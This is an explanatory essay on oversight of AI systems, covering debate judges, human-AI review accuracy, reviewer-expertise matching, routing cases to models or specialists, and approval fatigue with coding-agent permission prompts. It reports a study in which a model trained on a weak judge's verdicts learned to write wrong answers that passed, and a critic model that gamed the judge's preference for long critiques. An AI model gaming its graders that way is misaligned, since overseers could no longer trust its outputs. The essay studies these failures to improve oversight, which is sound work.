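When AI models judged the debates in Carro and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Gemma 3, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A debate gives a weak judge good arguments for the wrong answer as well as the right one.

Elasky and colleagues studied when adding a critic helps a judge. One model wrote a solution to a coding or logic problem and defended it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model, which could see the whole problem, judged whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer bad solutions and rejected about as many good ones as they did without the critic.

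In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to report the critic's objection rather than test it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the need to check the critic's claims is a serious obstacle for people outside their field. A programmer can run the input that a critic says will break a program, but a layperson usually has no similar way to check a claim about surgery.

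Debate may be more useful during training than in a single judgment. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. They then trained the same model to act as a critic too, rewarding it for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong.

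Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training went on. This matters more than the higher peak because nobody has the true answers in real use, so a developer wouldn't know when to stop training before accuracy fell.

The critic could also exploit the judge's preference for length. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which left less room for useful explanation. No people took part, so it is unclear whether a critic would protect human raters in the same way.

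### Is it better simply to trust the model?

Many of these methods did no better than accepting the model's answer every time. A review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Recchia and colleagues cite, similarly found that across 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

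Shi and colleagues ran the largest recent test, with 3,957 questions that include spotting lies by AI models, judging whether an AI agent's plan is safe, and checking facts. Groups of three people voted on each question. Without help, the groups got 62.5% right, while Claude Sonnet got 65.3%. But on 12.7% of the questions, the groups were right and Sonnet was wrong.

The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts and filled in the parts where its confidence was high. The table shows these results alongside those of the earlier experiments.

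| Study and type of help | Model alone | People with help | People with help, when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, exam questions | 57–66% | 75% | not reported |
| Bowman and colleagues, reading in five minutes | 59–67% | 77% | not reported |
| Recchia and colleagues, chat | 75% | 71% | about 38% |
| Recchia and colleagues, web research | 75% | 73–74% | no exact figure |
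| Shi and colleagues, candidate answers | 65% | 62% | 21% |
| Shi and colleagues, divided task | 63% | 64.5% | 22% |

The last column matters most for oversight. On questions that the models got wrong, Shi and colleagues' groups were right about 36% of the time without help, but only 21% or 22% of the time with it. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy on these questions fell because people with help agreed with the models more often, whether or not the models were right. For example, they recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without help, but only 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with a divided task.

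Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. On some questions about lies by AI models, Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its candidates was right. In those cases, people who chose one of the candidates picked the right one only 11% of the time, although they couldn't see which was Sonnet's top answer. Help that shows people evidence without the model's verdict may do less harm.

Shi and colleagues did not treat the differences between the groups as proof that the help caused them. They also chose tasks on which models scored below 70% in a first check, so people had more mistakes to catch than they would in most ordinary uses of a good model.

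When the model is usually right, accepting every answer is hard to beat on average. But it catches none of the model's mistakes, and catching them is the purpose of oversight. It is also useless for training, because good and bad answers get the same score.

The choice again depends on how much harm each kind of error does. On 1,000 questions like those in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, the model gets 250 wrong. People who chat with it correct about 94 of these but also overturn about 134 of its 750 right answers. Trusting the model gives 40 fewer errors in total but lets through 94 more wrong answers. If accepting a wrong answer does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, involving people does less harm overall.

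Now suppose the model is right 99% of the time and people behave as before. In 1,000 answers, they would correct about 4 of its 10 mistakes and overturn about 176 right answers. To justify involving them, accepting a wrong answer would have to be about 47 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That is unlikely for a history question, but quite possible when the decision is whether to let an AI agent delete a hospital's records.

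## How can a system tell that a reviewer is out of their depth?

Searching the web or asking an AI only partly makes up for missing knowledge, so it is often better to pass a case to someone who already has that knowledge. But the person assigning cases must first find out that the current reviewer lacks it. They can ask the reviewer, see whether several reviewers disagree, compare the case with the reviewer's past work, or slip in test cases with known answers.

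### The reviewer's own word

It is easy to ask reviewers how much they know, and people will often admit ignorance when they have nothing to lose. For *RATE*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) emailed AI researchers about papers that a text search had suggested they could review. The researchers read each title and abstract and rated their own expertise from 1 (none) to 5 (top expert). Of the 1,055 ratings, 57% were 3 or lower.

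*Enhancing Peer Review in Astronomy* (Carpenter, Corvillón and Shah, 2024) reports that in 2022, reviewers at ALMA, the radio observatory where applicants review one another's proposals, said they had "little or no knowledge" of the topic in 10% of their assignments. Some may have underestimated their knowledge, while others, particularly students, may have lacked experience.

Overconfidence is a bigger problem, because reviewers need some knowledge of a subject to realise what they are missing. The Egyptian speakers who mistook most Maghrebi texts for Egyptian are unlikely to have asked for a Maghrebi colleague. A model's help can make overconfidence worse, as it did in Bowman and colleagues' exam task.

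*Social Influence among Experts*, by Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, reports an experiment run with Harvard Medical School to test how firmly reviewers hold to their judgments. In it, 277 researchers at seven US medical schools reviewed 47 short proposals for using computation to solve health problems. They scored each proposal from 1 to 8 and rated their own confidence and expertise. They then saw a range of scores from "other reviewers", all higher or all lower than their own. The team had made these scores up and attributed them at random either to life scientists who worked on topics like the reviewer's or to data science researchers.

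Reviewers changed their own score in 47% of these reviews, nearly always by one point towards the invented scores. Nobody changed their score in 30 control reviews, where reviewers could do so but saw no other scores. Reviewers changed their score about as often when they were told the other scores came from their own discipline (48.1%) as when they were told the scores came from the other discipline (46.1%).

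This doesn't prove that reviewers ignore expertise. The proposals combined medicine and computing, so both groups had relevant knowledge. Reviewers may also have overlooked the label. With about 200 reviews of each kind, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference of 10 percentage points.

The results show more clearly which reviewers hold firm. Women changed their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men, and the most cited tenth of reviewers changed theirs about 27 points less often than the less cited half. These differences remained after the researchers allowed for stated confidence and expertise. Yet neither gender nor citation record predicted how far a reviewer's first score was from the other real reviewers' scores, which was the study's measure of review quality. A committee that trusted the reviewers who kept their scores would therefore favour men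 and highly cited scientists, with no evidence that they knew more about the proposal.

The experiment didn't vary the reviewers' time or knowledge. It also had no independent measure of the proposals' quality, so it can't show who was right to change their mind.

### A "cannot assess" button

A button for declining a case lets reviewers act on their doubts. Google's contractors could once skip Gemini prompts outside their expertise, but they lost that option. Android Authority quotes the new instruction to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand". According to Engadget, contractors were also supposed to note that they lacked the knowledge. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and required special consent forms. One contractor objected that skipping had made ratings more accurate, because the prompt could go to someone better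 qualified. Google replied that the ratings don't directly affect its algorithms.

A partial rating with a note can be more useful than a skip. A contractor who can't check a drug dose may still see that an answer ignores half the question. But this works only if someone reads the note. If the system averages the rating without the note, the contractor's guess about the dose counts as much as a cardiologist's judgment.

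Raters will also use the button less if it costs them money. Suppose a rater earns *g* for a right verdict, loses *l* for a wrong one and gets *s* for declining. If the rater has a probability *p* of being right, declining pays better when

*s* > *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*.

If raters lose nothing for wrong verdicts and earn nothing for declining, they will earn more on average by guessing. To make raters decline whenever they are less than 80% sure, an employer could pay 1 for each correct verdict (*g*), deduct 1 for each wrong one (*l*) and pay 0.6 for each skip (*s*). But a rater who declined everything would then earn 60% of the full rate for no work, so the employer would need to limit or check the skips. If the employer paid nothing for skips, it would have to deduct 4 for each wrong verdict, which few raters would accept.

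Penalties like those the Kenyan moderator faced over Tanzanian posts are worse, because moderators have no way to decline a post. They are punished for not knowing something and gain nothing by saying so.

Some raters will also decline cases that are just long or dull. Asking for a reason helps the system decide whether to find a different reviewer ("I don't know this drug") or allow more time ("this would take me an hour").

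### What disagreement can mean

It is possible to measure disagreement without knowing the right answer, which makes it a tempting signal. But when reviewers split over an AI model's answer about a heart drug, there are several possible reasons:

- They don't know the subject and are guessing.
- The evidence is unclear, so cardiologists would split too.
- They agree about the evidence but differ on how much risk is worth taking.

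A specialist can help when reviewers are guessing, but only better evidence would settle an unclear question, and neither will necessarily resolve a difference in values. Boudreau argues that some disagreement is normal even among well-qualified reviewers, because specialists trained in different methods notice different parts of the same paper. He expects such disagreement most in research at the edge of current knowledge.

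A system can't tell from the votes alone whether reviewers are split because they lack knowledge or because the question is hard. Five people guessing on a yes-or-no question will be unanimous about 6% of the time, compared with about 9% for five specialists who each have a 60% chance of being right on a hard question. Sending a sample of the split cases to several specialists can help. If the specialists mostly agree with one another, the first reviewers probably lacked knowledge.

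Agreement among reviewers can be even more misleading. A fifth Facebook reviewer from the same team would hardly have helped with the Burmese post, because the first four had all applied the same bad rule.

An earlier draft of the Harvard study, *Gender, Status, and Openness to Being Wrong* by Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, explains why in mathematical terms. Let *v* be the correlation between one judge's scores and true quality, and *c* the correlation between two judges' scores. For *n* similar judges, the correlation between their average score and true quality is

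*v*√*n* / √(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*),

which approaches *v*/√*c* as the number of judges grows. Suppose *v* is 0.3, so each judge knows a little:

| Number of judges | Judges share no errors (*c* = 0.09) | Judges share errors (*c* = 0.36) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.50 |

In the middle column, the judges agree only because each has some idea of the true quality. In the right-hand column, they also share a mistaken preference, perhaps for fluent prose, so they agree more but their average is worse. It therefore helps to choose judges who are likely to make different mistakes. The draft cites a study in which averaging forecasts from economists of different schools of thought worked better than averaging forecasts from economists with similar backgrounds.

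Assuming that a reviewer who disagrees with the others is a bad reviewer is risky for the same reason. Teplitskiy and colleagues measured a review's quality by how close its score was to the average of the other reviewers' scores. Suppose four general reviewers give a proposal 7 and a specialist who has spotted a fatal flaw gives it 3. The specialist is 4 points from the others' average and each general reviewer is only 1 point from theirs, so the specialist is the worst reviewer on this measure.

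Disagreement is also informative only if reviewers judge independently. Once they see one another's scores, many will move their own closer to the rest without having learned anything about the proposal. In the Harvard experiment, reviewers who had given very high scores lowered them 64% of the time, while those who had given very low scores raised them only 24% of the time. Sharing scores may therefore make a panel both more united and more negative. A system that uses disagreement to find doubtful cases should record all the scores before reviewers see one another's.

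### Comparing a case with the reviewer's past work

Large conferences can't ask thousands of reviewers about thousands of papers, so they use programs to estimate who knows what. A typical program works like this:

1. It collects the reviewer's recent papers, often just the titles and abstracts.
2. It turns each paper, and the new submission, into a list of numbers. The simplest method, TF-IDF, counts each word and multiplies the count by ln(*N*/*d*), where *N* is the number of papers in the collection and *d* is the number containing the word. Out of 1,000 papers, a word found in 900 gets a weight of 0.1 and a word found in 10 gets 4.6, so rare technical terms count most.
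3. It calculates how similar the lists are, usually as 1 minus the cosine distance that Boudreau and colleagues used for grant proposals.
4. It combines the similarities for all the reviewer's papers into one score, for instance by taking the average or the highest.
5. It assigns reviewers so that the scores are as high as possible, while limiting workloads and avoiding conflicts of interest.

Newer programs replace the word counts with numbers from a language model. Some of these models are trained on citations to give related papers similar numbers, even when the papers use different words.

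In *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem*, Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues (2023) tested how well such scores match researchers' own view of their expertise. They asked 58 computer scientists to name papers they had read in the past year and rate from 1 to 5 how qualified they were to review each one, which produced 477 ratings. For pairs of papers rated by the same person, they checked whether each program gave the higher score to the paper that person felt more qualified to review.

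In the easy pairs, the person had rated one paper at least 4 and the other at most 2. In the hard pairs, both ratings were at least 4 but differed. Guessing would get half of the pairs wrong.

| Program | Errors on easy pairs | Errors on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| TPMS (TF-IDF), titles and abstracts | 20% | 38% |
| TPMS, full texts | 16% | 36% |
| ELMo (general language model) | 30% | 43% |
| ACL (trained on abstracts in computational linguistics) | 22% | 38% |
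| Specter (trained on citations) | 15% | 43% |
| Specter+MFR (several lists of numbers per paper) | 12% | 40% |

Even the best program got about one in eight easy pairs wrong, and none did much better than guessing on hard pairs. The differences between the programs are less certain because the sample was small. The test may have been harder than real use, because the researchers had asked for some papers that might trick a program.

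The test was also too easy in one respect, because choosing the better of two papers for a reviewer doesn't show whether the reviewer is qualified to review either. If all the available reviewers were unqualified, a program could order every pair correctly and still assign a paper to one of them.

ALMA uses a program that sorts the words of past proposals into 50 topics and infers a reviewer's expertise from the proposals that person has worked on. Carpenter and colleagues first tried it on old assignments, which ALMA had made using keywords. The median similarity between a reviewer's inferred expertise and the assigned proposal was about 0.35 when reviewers called the topic their own field, 0.12 when they reported some knowledge and 0.04 when they reported little or none. But some self-declared experts had similarity scores near 0, and some reviewers who said they knew little had scores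 near 1.

When ALMA used the program to assign proposals in 2023, the share of assignments that reviewers called their own field rose from 45% to 65%, and the share they said they knew little or nothing about fell from 10% to 5%. The observatory also saved three to five days of swapping assignments by hand. This was a comparison between years, not a randomised trial, but reviewer turnover was about the same as the year before, so the program probably caused most of the improvement.

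Some matches were false. A proposal about polarization in the Sun looked similar to one about polarized dust in distant galaxies because both used the same unusual word, so ALMA also checked the keywords that applicants and reviewers had supplied. Close matches can also create conflicts of interest, since the person who knows a topic best may be competing for the same telescope time. Reviewers declared conflicts in 2.4% of assignments, up from 1.4%.

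These studies all score a program against reviewers' ratings of their own expertise, so a program could get a perfect score by reproducing their overconfidence. *exHarmony* (2025) instead treats a paper's author as its ideal reviewer and tests whether a program can find that person. This avoids self-ratings, but Stelmakh and colleagues point out that a program can recognise authors well and still be poor at judging who could review someone else's paper. Neither approach tests whether the reviewers' verdicts are right.

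### RATE and MERIT

Combining similarities across a reviewer's papers can give misleading results when one paper is atypical. Liu and colleagues give the example of a specialist in retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. The specialist once co-authored a paper on graph learning. If the program uses only the most similar paper, it will rank this reviewer highly for graph papers.

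The RATE system builds one profile per reviewer. A language model extracts keywords from each of the reviewer's papers from the past two years and joins them into a list, keeping repeats, so a term from ten papers appears ten times and a term from a one-off collaboration appears once. A second model turns the profile and the submission into numbers and compares them. This model learns from examples generated with a word-matching formula, so nobody has to label them.

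RATE ordered 77.4% of pairs correctly and TF-IDF 71.5%, averaged over the researchers' own ratings and Stelmakh and colleagues' set. Two large language models that scored each reviewer's suitability ordered about 60% correctly, probably partly because they often gave both options the same score, which counted as a failure.

A single similarity score also can't show which part of a paper a reviewer understands. *MERIT* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper that proposes a new training algorithm and tests it on a standard set of tasks. An expert on those tasks and an expert on training algorithms may both seem similar to the paper, but only the expert on training algorithms can judge its main contribution.

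MERIT therefore starts by working out what a reviewer of the paper needs to know. During training, a language model lists three to six kinds of expertise for each paper. One or two are "core" and have a weight of 5, while the others have 3 or 4. A smaller model then learns to look for evidence of each kind in a reviewer's publications. It should call the reviewer suitable only if there is evidence of at least one core kind and one other.

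The model's reward in training is the weighted share of the listed kinds that its analysis covers, or zero if its verdict contradicts the evidence. For example, if the weights are 5, 4 and 3 and the analysis misses the last kind, the reward is 9/12, or 0.75. The model can earn credit for noting that a reviewer has no relevant publications, so it doesn't need to invent a match.

Yang and colleagues tested MERIT on 610 pairs of papers and reviewers from Liu and colleagues' survey, counting a self-rating of 4 or 5 as suitable. The published percentages imply these numbers:

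| Method | Suitable reviewers accepted (of 254) | Unsuitable reviewers caught (of 356) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus, asked directly | 243 | 118 | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, told to list the expertise needed | 203 | 221 | 69.5% |
| MERIT | 208 | 229 | 71.6% |

The model that was asked directly accepted almost everyone and caught only a third of the unsuitable reviewers, while MERIT caught 64%. Most of the improvement seems to come from listing the expertise first, since an untrained model told to do this came close to MERIT.

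MERIT still let through 127 people who didn't consider themselves well qualified. Some had rated themselves 3, so they might have written a passable review. Like RATE, MERIT gives a minor co-author as much credit as the person who led the work. Both systems have been tested only on computer science.

Checking every possible reviewer this way would be too expensive for a large conference, so Yang and colleagues used MERIT's outputs to train a faster matching program. It ordered 77.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 76.9% for RATE in the same tests.

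None of this helps much with reviewers who have published nothing, who probably include many of the people who rate AI answers. The most useful record for them is how well they have judged similar items before.

### Hidden test items

An employer can build that record by mixing items with known answers into the ordinary work, without telling raters which ones they are. Unlike the other signals, this measures accuracy directly.

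The test needs enough items. If raters must get 14 of 20 yes-or-no items right to pass, someone who guesses will pass about 6% of the time, and someone who is right 85% of the time will fail about 2% of the time. With only five items and a pass mark of four, the guesser would pass 19% of the time.

The test items also have to cover each subject separately. Suppose a rater is right on 95% of ordinary questions but only 50% of cardiology questions, and cardiology makes up 5% of the test. The overall score will be about 93%, which looks excellent. Testing ten subjects with 20 items each takes 200 test items per rater. If one item in 20 is a test item, the rater will have judged 4,000 items before the record is complete.

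Raters may also learn to recognise test items, especially if the same ones keep appearing or look easier than the rest. And the answer key can be wrong. If general reviewers wrote it, a specialist who notices their mistake will lose marks for a correct answer. Both translators the Oversight Board consulted would have failed a test whose key was written under Facebook's rule for Burmese posts.

The main limit of test questions is that many of the cases that most need a specialist have no known answer. Nobody can say for certain how important a new paper will be, and people from different cultures may reasonably disagree about whether a joke is offensive. Test questions must already have settled answers, and a rater who does well on them may still do badly on new questions.

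Planting errors in a paper, as the *BMJ* did, avoids part of this problem, because the person who planted them knows what reviewers should find. A journal could plant errors that only a statistician or a cardiologist would notice, and see which reviewers catch them. This would show who misses a known kind of flaw, but not who can recognise an unusual idea that is right.

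## When should a case go to a model, a general reviewer or a specialist?

Even if a system knows roughly how often each judge is wrong about a kind of case, perhaps from hidden test items, it still has to decide who gets the next one. Sending everything to the most accurate judge would be simplest, but specialists are expensive and there are too few of them. Routing means deciding which judge, human or machine, gets which case. A sensible rule is to choose the judge with the lowest expected total cost:

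probability of an error × cost of an error + cost of the judgment.

*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) suggests the same formula for the cost of using an expert: a weighted error plus a fixed fee. Here is an invented example:

| Judge | Error rate | Cost of judgment | Total if an error costs 100 | Total if an error costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
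| Model | 30% | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| General reviewer | 35% | 5 | 40 | 75 |
| Specialist | 10% | 25 | 35 | 45 |

If an error costs 100, the model is the best choice, although it is wrong three times as often as the specialist. If an error costs 200, the specialist is best. The switch comes at the error cost *L* that makes their totals equal:

0.30*L* = 0.10*L* + 25, so *L* = 125.

In other words, using the specialist for 100 cases costs 2,500 and prevents 20 errors, or 125 per error prevented.

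The general reviewer is never the best choice here, because they cost more than the model and are wrong more often. If their error rate were 20%, they would be the best choice whenever the cost of an error was between 50 and 200.

Models aren't always cheap, either. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares the costs of labelling opinions in texts. Labels from three crowdworkers cost about £0.41 per example. A self-hosted model would cost at most about $0.0025, but GPT-5.2 Pro would cost about $0.36.

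The two kinds of error may also need different prices. Suppose a false acceptance costs 200 and a false rejection only 40, and the judges' overall error rates are the same as before:

| Judge | False acceptances | False rejections | Cost of judgment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 25% | 5% | 0 | 52 |
| General reviewer | 10% | 25% | 5 | 35 |
| Specialist | 5% | 5% | 25 | 37 |

Now the general reviewer is the best choice despite making the most errors, because most of them are the cheap kind.

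### Learning to defer

The rule needs error rates for the case in hand, and an average over all cases can be badly wrong for a particular one. Learning to defer is a group of methods for estimating these quantities from data. Madras and colleagues framed the problem in 2018, according to *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025). A typical system has a classifier, which answers, and a "rejector", which decides whether to pass the case to an expert. A simple version works like this:

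1. Developers collect past cases with the right answer, the model's answer and the expert's answer.
2. They train the rejector to recognise the cases on which the model is likely to do worse than the expert.
3. When a new case *x* arrives, the rejector passes it on if the expected saving is greater than the cost *c* of asking the expert.

If *p*_M(*x*) and *p*_E(*x*) are the chances that the model and the expert get this case wrong, the system should defer when

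(*p*_M(*x*) − *p*_E(*x*)) × *L* > *c*.

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) contrasts learning to defer with the older idea of learning to reject, which doesn't model how well the expert will do. The difference matters when a case is hard for everyone. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of misreading a post in Maghrebi Arabic, and the only available reviewer is an Egyptian with a 60% chance of misreading it. A system that uses only the model's uncertainty would pass the post on, raising the chance of an error from 40% to 60%. A system that also estimates the reviewer's error rate would leave the post with the model or look for another reviewer.

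To compare three specialists on 1,000 past cases, a developer may need 3,000 specialist judgments before the system saves any work. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* criticises earlier research for mostly assuming that such judgments are already available, and limits the number of expert answers used during training.

The expert's answer also doesn't have to be final. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) is about systems that learn to correct the answers they get. This could help with an expert who errs predictably, such as a reviewer who is consistently too harsh.

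#### Setting a maximum error rate

It can be hard to say how much harm an error does, so *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set a maximum error rate instead and looks for the cheapest way to stay below it. Each case gets an uncertainty score from 0 to 1. A fast model labels the cases below a lower threshold, a slower reasoning model labels those between the lower and upper thresholds, and people label the rest.

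To choose the thresholds, the researchers take a sample of cases and get human labels for a random share of them. They estimate the error rate that each pair of thresholds would produce, add a safety margin, and pick the cheapest pair that stays within the limit. If people label all *n* sample cases and a pair of thresholds gets a share *e* of them wrong, the estimate with a 95% safety margin is about

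*e* + 1.645 × √(*e*(1 − *e*)/*n*).

With 35 errors in 1,000 cases, the observed error rate is 3.5% and the upper estimate is 4.5%, which is within a 5% limit. With 7 errors in 200 cases, the observed rate is the same, but the upper estimate is 5.6%, so the thresholds fail. With a small sample, the system therefore has to send more cases to people.

On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, the method cut the cost of labelling by 78.51% while keeping the error rate below 5%. But Zeng and colleagues treat human labels as correct, so their calculation never counts an error when a case goes to a person. The 5% limit also applies only to the average error rate, so, as with hidden test items, good results on common subjects can hide bad ones on a rare subject.

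### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested a simple form of routing at Google DeepMind with human reviewers. They took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users' prompts. Carefully chosen raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated these labels as correct.

The AI rater split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict, so 31 out of 50 meant a confidence of 0.62. This confidence was fairly well calibrated, meaning it roughly matched how often the model was right.

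The human raters were 475 people from Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. Jain and colleagues screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. The raters could research each sentence online, and each sentence got about 5.5 ratings. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote and 87.7% for the model.

People did better than the model on the sentences it was unsure about. The published figures imply the results in the last column.

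| | All 1,918 sentences | 280 with confidence of 0.62 or lower | Other 1,638 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 87.7% | 60.5% | 92.4% |
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% | 82.2% |

Jain and colleagues therefore used the human verdict for the 280 uncertain sentences and the model's verdict for the other 1,638. The model got about 1,513 of its sentences right, and people got about 200 of theirs. That makes 1,713 out of 1,918, or 89.3%, which matches the published result.

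Adding human raters improved accuracy over the model alone by only 1.6 percentage points, or about 30 more correct answers out of 1,918. But people rated only 280 of the sentences (15%), and those contained nearly half of the model's errors.

The result may be slightly too favourable, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the improvement. The best threshold might be different for new sentences. Still, a range of thresholds below 0.74 beat the model alone, so the improvement doesn't depend on choosing one exact threshold.

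In the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed in 2024, combining people with AI tended to help only where people were better than the AI. Routing also helps explain this pattern. The AI was better on the full set of sentences, where people didn't surpass it even with its help, but people were better on the 280 uncertain ones. Routing can therefore find cases where human judgment is still useful, even when the model is better overall.

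### Showing evidence without a verdict

After a case goes to a person, the model can still help. But it was wrong on almost 40% of the 280 uncertain sentences, so its help could easily mislead. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with no help, using a separate group of about 70 people for each.

Only one kind of help improved overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount. It showed people the search results and the quotations the model had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict. When the model's hidden verdict was right, people with this help were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

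Adding the model's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the model was right, but when it was wrong, people relied on it too much and did significantly worse than they would have done alone. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Showing the model's confidence as well didn't solve the problem, even though the confidence figures were fairly accurate and people were told that the verdict could be wrong.

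One group saw two opposing arguments, in a simple form of debate. They did not over-rely on the model, but they were no more accurate than people without help. They had at least twice as much text to read as any other group, and many of them may have ignored it for that reason.

The researchers then collected more ratings from people who saw only the evidence. A majority vote of these people was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%.

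The evidence may not explain all of the rise from 89.3%. That figure came from the first round, whereas the new raters could include people who had already practised in the earlier experiments. In a later round, people with no help from the model reached 90.3% under the same routing rule, so practice alone could account for about half of the improvement.

By that later round, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. Showing them the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the model's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues attribute the change to practice. But raters had also slowed down, from about 25 sentences an hour in the first round to an average of 13 in the last. The study deliberately varied the help people received but not their time or knowledge, so it is hard to say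 how much of the improvement came from skill and how much from taking longer.

The best threshold and the best kind of help can change as the raters change. A developer who measures the raters only once could end up giving them help that makes their ratings worse.

### Confident errors

After the best combination of routing and help, about 169 of the 1,918 verdicts were still wrong. About 125 of these errors were on sentences that weren't sent to a person because the model's confidence was above 0.62. Sending them to the same raters wouldn't have solved the problem, because in the first round people made about 290 errors on the 1,638 sentences left to the model, more than twice as many as the model did. Only a more accurate judge or a better way to detect the model's likely errors would help.

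A system that learns as it goes can also stay overconfident because its mistakes go undetected. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study a system that either accepts a model's answer or sends the case to an expert. Only the cases sent to an expert are checked, so the system gets no feedback on the answers it accepts.

Suppose the model is right 70% of the time when it reports high confidence. There is a 17% chance that the first five such answers the experts check will all be right. If they are, a system that relies only on those five results will estimate the model's high-confidence accuracy at 100%, stop sending these cases to experts, and never get the data that would correct the estimate.

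Saketos and colleagues avoid this by making the system pessimistic. Instead of the model's observed accuracy at each level of confidence, the system uses the lowest accuracy that is still reasonably consistent with the record. If experts have checked *n* answers and found them all right, and the system expects to run for *T* rounds, that lower limit is

(*T* × ln *T*)^(−1/*n*).

In a run of 1,000 rounds, five right answers out of five put the lower limit on the model's accuracy at only 17%, so the system keeps asking experts. After fifty out of fifty, the limit rises to 84%. Relying on the lower limit takes more expert time at first, because experts check many answers that were right, but it reduces the risk of trusting the model too early.

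But the system can still stop checking a kind of case once the record looks good enough. If the model later gets worse at those cases, perhaps because users start asking about a new drug, the system won't detect the decline. It therefore makes sense to keep checking a random sample of accepted answers. In the Google DeepMind study, a 5% sample of the sentences the model kept would have contained 82 sentences and about six errors, enough to show that confident errors exist but not to estimate their rate precisely.

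### Specialists with too much to review

The basic rule treats the cost of a specialist as fixed, but a specialist who takes one case delays all the others. Saketos and colleagues include this delay in the cost of deferral. Suppose each waiting case costs *h* per round, and the specialist has a probability *μ* of finishing a case in any round. If no more cases arrive, clearing a queue of *b* cases costs on average

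*hb*(*b* + 1)/(2*μ*),

so adding one more case to the queue costs an extra *h*(*b* + 1)/*μ*.

If *h* is 1 and *μ* is 0.5, this adds 2 to the cost when the queue is empty and 20 when nine cases are already waiting. With nine cases waiting, the specialist's total cost per judgment in the earlier example would rise from 25 to 45, and the specialist would be worth using only if an error cost more than 225, up from 125. The same case might therefore go to a specialist when the queue is short and to the model when it is long. The full method also accounts for cases that will arrive later.

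Saketos and colleagues tested this on medical exam questions. Whether the system took the queue into account made no difference when the expert could answer each question before the next arrived, but ignoring the queue made the results worse when the expert was slower.

Their calculation assumes that experts are always right, however long the queue, but a specialist who has to hurry may start making a general reviewer's mistakes. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches that focused their effort, such as checking borderline grades or the kinds of answer the AI tended to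 misjudge.

The workshops were about how experts experience this work, so they don't show how many grading errors the experts missed. But a routing system that uses a specialist's error rate from unhurried work will underestimate their errors if it gives them 82 cases in 20 minutes.

### How often people approve a coding agent's requests

Coding agents provide unusually good figures on what happens when a system asks people too often. The coding agent Claude Code used to ask for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

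According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. This alone doesn't prove they are careless, since most commands are probably safe. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they pay more attention to larger, less frequent decisions, though they may also reject plans simply because they want something different.

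In an experiment, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a model that checks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

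The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and it doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in this experiment. That number matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught every dangerous command. The study didn't vary the testers' time or knowledge, but the commands were clearly dangerous, so inattention is a more likely explanation than ignorance.

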